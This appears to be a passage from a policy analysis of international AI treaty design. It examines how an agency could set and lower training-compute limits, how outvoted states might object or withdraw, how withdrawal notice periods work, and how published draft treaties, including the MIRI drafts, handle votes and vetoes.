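The three costs leave out an objection's effect on the other members. Suppose a limit on some activity costs each of these members 3 and brings each of them 5 if everyone obeys, and that the benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of the activity that escapes the limit. If an objector accounts for 10% of the activity, the others still get 4.5 each, which is more than the limit costs them. If it accounts for half, they get 2.5 and have reason to object as well. They break even when the objector's share is 40%.

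The whaling moratorium survived even though the states that objected to it took 97% of the catch in its first seasons. But most of the members that stayed bound had no whaling industry, so they gave up almost nothing by complying. Most countries train no frontier models, so they could accept a lower training-compute threshold just as easily. The United States and China would each have to give something up, and each would watch what the other did. If one objected, the other probably would too, and the lower threshold would not apply to most frontier training.

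### How often states leave

Studies of exit can test parts of this, though none follows states that have just lost a vote. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) give the largest count for international organizations in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief based on their book. Using mainly press reports, they found 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, in data covering 198 countries and 534 organizations. Exits from treaties in general are more common. Helfer counted 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004 from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, or about 26 a year, and most attracted little attention.

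The low number for organizations suggests that G is usually high compared with the burden of any single rule. Threats to leave are much more common than exits, and by one calculation in the brief, states carry out only about 10% of them. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but it negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled the notice before it took effect. Such threats are part of the bargaining, and a majority that gave in to every one would usually be conceding to a state that would have stayed anyway.

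Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a state is more likely to leave if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members. This fits the model if we add up the state's losses over several votes. A state that values membership at 10 would obey one rule that made it worse off by 4, but might leave after the third such rule. It may leave earlier if it expects to keep being outvoted.

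They also find that states in relative decline leave more often, because their bargaining position will only get worse, while rising states have reason to wait. A country whose lead in AI is shrinking might therefore be most tempted to threaten to leave.

They find that states are no more likely to leave organizations with strong authority or tough enforcement than weaker ones, which is their most encouraging result for supporters of binding rules. But governments may create strong organizations only where they expect to agree with most of the decisions. In the survey of environmental treaties, those that bind outvoted states are rarer when the United States or Russia is a party, so the cases most likely to end in exit may never have arisen.

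The evidence that opt-outs prevent exit is also thin. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend letting dissatisfied states adjust their obligations temporarily, which they think may prevent withdrawals, but they do not measure the effect. In one counterexample, the Netherlands left the whaling commission in 1959 in a dispute over quotas, although it had the right to object to any new catch limit. It returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and came back in 1977. One possible explanation is that an objection frees a state from a limit without restraining its competitors.

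More than half of the states that withdraw from an organization eventually rejoin it. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, twice, and in 2025 it announced a third departure. A temporary exit does limited harm to an organization that sets standards or runs programmes for decades. It could do much more harm to an AI agency, because a state might leave, train a model that the rules forbid, and then rejoin.

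**Other members' reactions.** One exit doesn't normally lead to others, but the departure of a powerful state makes them more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries withdrew by 2017. They may have been following Britain, or may have had the same complaints. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), by the same two researchers, casts doubt on a general link between withdrawals and an organization's collapse. In a later brief, they add that losing founding members does raise the risk. The United States and China would presumably both be founders of an AI agency.

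Schmidt, a political scientist who used a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that leaving a treaty also damages a state's relations with the remaining members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. G therefore includes some future cooperation on other subjects, so even a self-sufficient state has a reason to stay, although a government that expects few benefits from such cooperation will give that reason little weight.

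### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Treaty drafters can make leaving easier or harder through the withdrawal clause. Helfer found that some treaties let a state leave at any time. Others forbid exit for the first few years, allow it only at fixed intervals or on a single occasion, or end a state's membership automatically when it ratifies a successor treaty. Some have no provision on exit. The most common clause requires advance notice, and most treaties don't require a state to give reasons.

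An easy exit works like insurance, so more states may join and they may accept stricter rules. But it also encourages members to leave, or threaten to, whenever a rule becomes inconvenient. The others then have less reason to invest in complying, because their partners may soon leave.

A long notice period is one possible compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the theoretical argument, citing Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). A state can join knowing it can leave if circumstances change, and the waiting period protects it from another member's sudden departure. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, most international organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year, which also gives the other members time to negotiate.

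Forbidding exit doesn't always stop states from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Yet Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, although neither organization's founding treaty provided for exit. When they returned, the organizations treated them as members that had only stopped participating. Helfer concludes that forbidding exit may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

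### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

The most detailed discussion of exit from an AI treaty is in Finke's workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model. He also assumes they can't remotely shut down each other's data centres, so a member's main reason to comply is its reputation.

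His main question is when the members should raise the cap. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

He bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed expansion of a frontier data centre took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to act at about the time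 the rival data centre was ready.

Finke points out that this depends on current building times and on members being unable to predict or prevent the rival's expansion. If construction became faster, the same reasoning would support a shorter notice period. If the members could track chips worldwide, they would get earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

Four months is fairly short by international standards. It is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so close to three quarters of them have longer ones. Finke's own survey of comparable treaties includes the following:

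| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START, its 1991 predecessor | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No exit for about 14 years; one state's notice ended the treaty |

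The Biological Weapons Convention and the two START treaties have the shortest notice periods, perhaps because their members did not want to wait a year if they thought their security was at risk. However, the naval powers of 1922 accepted a long wait, and their treaty let a state leave without giving a reason. The three later weapons treaties require a state to name the extraordinary events that justify leaving, but generally let it judge whether those events are serious enough. An outvoted government could therefore try to present a lost vote, or the advantage a new rule gave its rivals, as an extraordinary event.

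Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the controversial withdrawals from two nuclear arms treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But the naval treaty let its members withdraw by giving notice, and Japan ended it that way. Helfer's examples suggest that a leading AI state that badly wanted to leave would do so even without a clause, and the others might then lose their four months of warning.

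Finke chose his notice period with an outside rival in mind, and it would work differently after a lost vote. Suppose an AI agency could lower its training-compute threshold by majority vote, with the change taking effect after six months, as ozone adjustments normally do. An outvoted member that immediately gave four months' notice would leave two months before the new threshold applied. If the notice period were a year, the member would have to obey the new threshold for six months or break the rule while still a member. A four-month notice period, short enough to reassure members about an outside rival, would therefore let an outvoted state avoid the new rule completely unless the rule took effect in less than four months.

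## Which procedure could fit an AI agency's technical rules

Published drafts of AI treaties differ on whether the members could outvote a leading AI state. In one, a majority of a fifteen-member council can change the training limit for everyone. Another draft from the same institute repeats much of that text but lets the United States and China each block any change.

### A council majority that binds everyone

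The majority version is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, makes states report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and restricts research into better training methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the ban's threshold.

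The agency in the If Anyone Builds It draft has an Executive Council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, the parties elect the other ten, and no member has a veto. The agency's director-general proposes a new limit or definition, and the Council tries to reach consensus. If it hasn't done so within 24 hours, article III lets a majority of the members present and voting decide. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough. The ten elected members could cut the training limit while all five permanent members were absent.

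If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft gives outvoted states no opt-out. Oddly, the Council needs two thirds of its members to exempt a single project from the limit, such as a medical model, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone.

Changes to the main text, to the purposes of its articles or to the voting rules need an amendment under article XIV. At least a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires every party to accept it, "with no negative votes". But under paragraph 5 of the If Anyone Builds It text, a change the Council recommends counts as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days.

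The two paragraphs treat silence differently. Suppose the Council recommends an amendment to 190 parties, of which 120 accept it in writing and 70 do nothing. The amendment passes on day 90 under paragraph 5, but under paragraph 4 alone it cannot pass until the other 70 accept, which may never happen. One could reconcile the two by reading paragraph 5 as explaining how parties accept, so that silence counts as acceptance under paragraph 4, or by treating it as a fast route for proposals that the Council supports, with paragraph 4 covering the rest.

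On either reading, a single rejection blocks the amendment. Paragraph 5 resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes. Under the Convention, however, an objection sends the change to a conference that can approve it by a two-thirds majority, and the AI draft has no such step.

The boundary between a technical change and an amendment is a bigger problem. The training limit is in the main text, but article IV lets the agency change it by the Council's procedure, and nothing limits the size of the change. A Council majority could cut it from 10^24 to 10^18 FLOP, which would end practically all language-model training, and argue that the article's purpose had not changed. An outvoted state could start a dispute, but the Council would hear it. The drafters also expect numbers like this to end up outside the main text. If they moved the limit to an annex, the conference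 of all parties might have to approve changes to it, because article III gives that body the power to revise annexes.

The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so it would be unfair to hold them to every word. But a government deciding whether to join would look closely at these clauses.

### A veto for each leading state

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the other version, written for MIRI's technical governance team. It keeps the 10^24 FLOP ban and the director-general's 30-day emergency power, but its Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any Council decision, and each can veto any decision by the agency's technical staff.

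They give three main reasons:

- No AI agreement would work without both countries, and both will have an outsized say in practice, so the voting rules should reflect this.
- The agency can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. Its technical staff can also act first, provided that neither country vetoes the decision.
- Powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. The draft therefore leaves open which other states might negotiate a seat on the Council.

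Two governments can settle a question much faster than 190, but only if they agree, because they can't resolve a disagreement by vote. Each new Council member would add another veto.

The draft gives the United States and China a second kind of veto. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, in any member state, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. If China vetoed a lower limit, American inspectors could withhold approval from the Chinese runs that the lower limit would have banned. China could retaliate in the same way, so a dispute over the limit might stop medium-sized training runs in both countries.

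Other members have no vote, but the Council can invite some of them to its discussions. They would join mainly for security and for access to AI chips, which the draft denies to non-members.

### How other proposals would revise a threshold

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also starts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulates systems above 10^21. The parties would review the ban in Geneva at least once a year, and a future agency would adjust both thresholds. But the draft has no voting rule or amendment clause. Until the parties agreed on a rule, the Vienna default would presumably apply, so a state that refused a lower threshold would keep the old one.

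In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023, which would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Their examples of quick revision are the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a vetoed California bill, each of which gave a public office the job of revising the threshold. Those offices set rules for companies in their own jurisdictions, so the examples offer little guidance on what to do when a sovereign state loses a vote.

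Some proposals rely less on a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would use one only to decide which models need close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of those models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The framework convention proposed through CIGI, a Canadian think tank, would ban development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety measures existed. A threshold defined by risk doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but governments would have to agree on how dangerous each new model is. That would give an outvoted state more to dispute than a numerical threshold would.

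Trager and co-authors propose that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI, modeled partly on ICAO, the civil aviation agency. If the body also copied ICAO's rule on differences, a state could notify it that it applies a different threshold, and other states could refuse to recognize that state's certificate. Refusal would be effective against a country that needs foreign markets or chips, but much less effective against the United States.

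The proposals also differ widely on the initial limit for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set strict training limits of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government is close to accepting limits of this kind. President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He added that the United States would not allow anything that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

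Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump the same day that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (*China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Yeni Şafak). Supporting a UN role doesn't commit China to binding training limits, let alone to limits it voted against.

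The two governments have agreed to much more modest measures. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

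Even the incident channel needs more work. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit might have achieved close to the most that current relations allow.

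These positions may be a poor guide to how either country would behave inside an agency. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. A government that signed a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have changed its mind about the danger, and might be more willing to accept later cuts.

### How quickly a training limit goes out of date

A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser every year, because developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only 1/*g^t* of the original compute for the same capability. The limit therefore needs to be cut tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, when *g^t* = 10, which is after *t* = log 10 / log *g* years. This takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold.

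Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' benchmark results with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is about sixfold overall and about ninefold for frontier models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until a tenfold cut is due |
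|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | 3.3 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6× | 1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9× | 1.05 |

The uncertainty is much wider than the table shows. Depending on the models used, the overall estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranges from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. At the fiftyfold rate, the tenfold cut would be due in seven months.

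A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one step, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains also depend on scale. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, progress over a decade may have been about twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. At the slower pace, a tenfold cut would be due after almost eight years. The gains seem to have been greater for the far larger runs covered by a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but further cuts might become less urgent as the limit falls.

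An ozone-style adjustment normally takes about a year from proposal to entry into force. If efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year, a limit based on the efficiency measured at the time of the proposal will be three or six times too high when it takes effect. The London adjustments took about 2.4 years, including the expert panels' work. At that pace, the limit would be about 14 times too high with threefold yearly gains and more than 70 times too high with sixfold gains. The members can avoid this by basing the limit on the efficiency they expect on the starting date, but they then have to agree on a forecast as well as a measurement.

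Restricting research could slow the whole process, which is one reason both MIRI drafts restrict it, but sudden jumps would still be possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Lowering the training limit may still not hold capability constant, because newer methods also improve a model after training by letting it use more compute when it answers. The calculations above leave this out.

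### One cut under four procedures

A hypothetical agency has 190 members and a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. On 1 January 2030, its staff propose cutting the limit to 10^23 FLOP. The members adopt the cut on 1 July, and the agency notifies them the same day. Of the two leading AI states, country A votes against the cut and country B votes for it. The table applies the time limits of the whaling convention, the Montreal Protocol and the South Pacific fisheries convention to this case. The last row assumes that A has a veto.

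| Procedure | Who must keep to 10^23 | Starting when | A's likely next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free objection | Every member that doesn't object | Late December 2030, if A objects | Continues under the old limit |
| Binding adjustment | Every member | 1 January 2031 | Trains what it can beforehand, then complies or leaves |
| Reviewed objection | Every other member at first, and A if it loses the review | Late September 2030, or mid-November at the earliest for A | Offers a substitute measure |
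| Veto | Nobody | Never | Carries on, or asks for something in return for its consent |

**Free objection.** If A objects, B has until late December to do the same. It has a strong reason to, because otherwise A could use ten times as much compute, an advantage equal to 1.3 to 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at the rates above. By comparison, an estimate that Finke uses puts the United States only about seven months ahead of China. If B objects too, the cut binds only the other 188 members, most of which train nothing near the limit. A and B would at least still be bound by the old limit of 10^24.

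Under binding adjustment, A has six months between the notice and the new limit, which is plenty of time to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips both drafts use as their unit of computing power, need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run every week, and the agency could not undo those runs when the new limit began.

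A could also leave. The If Anyone Builds It draft would require 12 months' notice, so even if A gave notice on the day of the vote, the new limit would still bind it for the first half of 2031. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could sabotage or even bomb its data centres. As written, these terms make leaving far worse for A than obeying. But a nuclear power determined to leave might keep its chips and dare the others to act, and a government that foresaw such a confrontation might never join.

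**Reviewed objection.** A would have to show that the cut discriminated unjustifiably or broke the treaty. Its best argument might be that the cut affects only the two countries that train large models, but a panel could answer that a limit on large training runs would inevitably do that.

A would also need to offer an equivalent measure. Stricter safety tests would be hard to compare with a lower limit, but A could offer to keep using old algorithms. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since the treaty began, a 10^24 FLOP run with the original methods gives roughly the same capability as a 10^23 FLOP run with the new ones. Scher and colleagues already propose that inspectors check that runs above 10^22 FLOP use only approved techniques, so a panel could build on those inspections. Verification is the weak point, because A would have to let foreign inspectors read its training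 code, and the check would depend on their recognizing any new method in it.

**Veto.** If A can veto a cut to the limit, it has no reason to leave the agreement, but B, which supports the cut, may have one. While the limit stays unchanged, A and any other country with enough chips can train more capable models every year. If B joined to prevent that, each vetoed cut makes the agreement less useful to it. The emergency power in the MIRI draft would gain B at most 30 days.

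### Which rules can tolerate an objector

The agency doesn't need the same procedure for all its rules. Its founders could give states more freedom to object to a rule when other states would lose little from the objection.

Reporting formats are the easiest case. If one state reports incidents in its own format, the agency has to convert the reports and may be slow to notice a pattern. ICAO's approach would be enough: it sets a common standard and requires states to report any difference from it, even if they do so late. The United States and China are now discussing something close to this.

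The method of counting compute belongs with the training limits rather than the reporting formats, because changing it can change which training runs are legal. The If Anyone Builds It draft counts either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, while Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations. Suppose an agency had been counting each 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and then decided to count it in full. The official size of an 8-bit training run would double, and some legal runs would become illegal even though the limit was still 10^24. Every state benefits from having a single method, but changing that method can hurt some of them.

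A state that uses its own test methods does more harm, because its tests may miss a dangerous capability. But experts have good reasons to disagree about tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly alter the results, and that Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't think current tests can certify a system as safe. A reviewed objection therefore suits rules on test methods. The panel could run the state's test and the agency's test on the same models, and reject the state's test if it missed dangers that the agency's caught. The state would have to give the panel access to the models, but it wouldn't have to stop training them.

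Chip definitions are different, because a state that objected to one could hide violations of other rules. Both MIRI drafts exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s from inspection. A cluster of that size would need almost two years for a 10^24 run, but only about ten weeks for a 10^23 run. If the agency lowered the training limit to 10^23, it would have to inspect clusters as small as one or two chips to keep the old safety margin. A state that accepted the lower limit but rejected the new inspection threshold could break the limit undetected.

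So the founders shouldn't let states object freely to chip definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure is a better model, since its conference can bind a state that objects. Some states would still resist. Chips are already part of the rivalry between the two leading states. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China opposed the move. A wider definition could also bring military computers under inspection. But inspection by itself doesn't reduce what a state can build, so a leading state might give up its right to object to chip definitions sooner than its right to object to training limits.

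The MIRI drafts also let the agency redefine which research states must ban. If a state objected to a new definition and its researchers then published a much more efficient training method, any developer in the world could use it, and the training limit would become looser in every country at once. Persuading the objector to comply later wouldn't reverse this.

Training limits are the hardest case, because the states whose compliance matters most would also give up the most by complying. If states could object freely, both leading AI states would probably exempt themselves, while a vote that bound them might lead one to leave the agency.

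### Binding changes within a fixed range

The founders could give up some flexibility to make binding votes more acceptable. For example, the treaty could let a two-thirds majority set the training limit anywhere between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP but require every state to ratify a change beyond that range.

The main advantage is that a government would know before joining the strictest limit the others could impose on it. Its legislature could also approve the whole range at once. In the United States, this would weaken the complaint that foreign governments were making American law, because Congress would have accepted every possible result in advance. The ozone treaty has a similar boundary, since the parties can vote only on chemicals it already lists.

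But repeated cuts would eventually use up a range set in FLOP. Starting from 10^24, members would reach the lower end within 1.3 to 2.1 years if they lowered the limit to hold capability constant. Any further cut would need ratification, which took over two years for the London Amendment. A lower end of 10^21 would last four to six years, but a state that accepted it would have agreed in advance to a limit a thousand times stricter than the first one, so the range would give it little protection.

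The treaty could instead restrict how fast the limit may fall, for example to no more than tenfold in any two years. Companies could then plan their data centres with some confidence. If efficiency triples each year, holding capability constant requires a ninefold cut over two years, which this rule allows. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the required cut is 36-fold, so the limit would be 3.6 times too high after two years.

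### Cuts that happen unless the members stop them

With either version, the majority must win a new vote for every cut. The treaty could instead schedule the limit to fall to a third of its previous level every January unless the members vote to stop it. The 1987 ozone text treated its largest CFC cut this way. A leading AI state could not block a scheduled cut by voting no. It would have accepted the schedule when it joined, as its rival did at the same time.

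The schedule would still rest on a guess about efficiency. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the limit would become twice as loose every year. If the research ban worked and efficiency stood still, the limit would become three times stricter every year for no reason. A default can also bind a minority indefinitely. Under the whaling moratorium, Japan could never find the votes for a new catch limit and eventually left the International Whaling Commission. An AI schedule should therefore expire after a few years unless the members renew it.

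The limit would soon reach a practical floor in any case. After four cuts it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in little more than a week. The agency would then have to monitor very small clusters or rely on the research ban.

Changes to the schedule would also need a voting rule. The strongest case is for a rule that requires both leading states to agree and then binds every other member. The ozone procedure seems to have worked best when it extended cuts that the most powerful countries already supported, and this rule would likewise extend what the two leading states had agreed. A test based on computing power, like the 1987 test based on CFC consumption, would treat those two states less equally. If the United States had 60% of the world's AI compute and China 20%, requiring the majority to represent at least half of that compute would give a veto to the United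 States but not to China.

The United States and China could loosen the rules to suit themselves, while other members would face the same danger from a powerful model without having any say over the limit. The founders could guard against this by making it harder to loosen a limit than to tighten it. Both leading states would have to agree to any change, but raising the limit or stopping a scheduled cut would also need the approval of three quarters of all members. The two might refuse to join on those terms, which would give other countries power over what American and Chinese companies may build. But without some check of this kind, smaller countries would have less reason to accept inspections and binding cuts.

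No schedule can account for a discovery as large as the transformer, and an ordinary adjustment takes about a year. The director-general could impose an emergency limit sooner, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If either leading state could block approval, it could let the limit lapse and then start training with the new method. Letting a Council majority approve the limit would prevent this, but it would also bind an outvoted leading state just when that state had the most to gain from breaking the rule or leaving.
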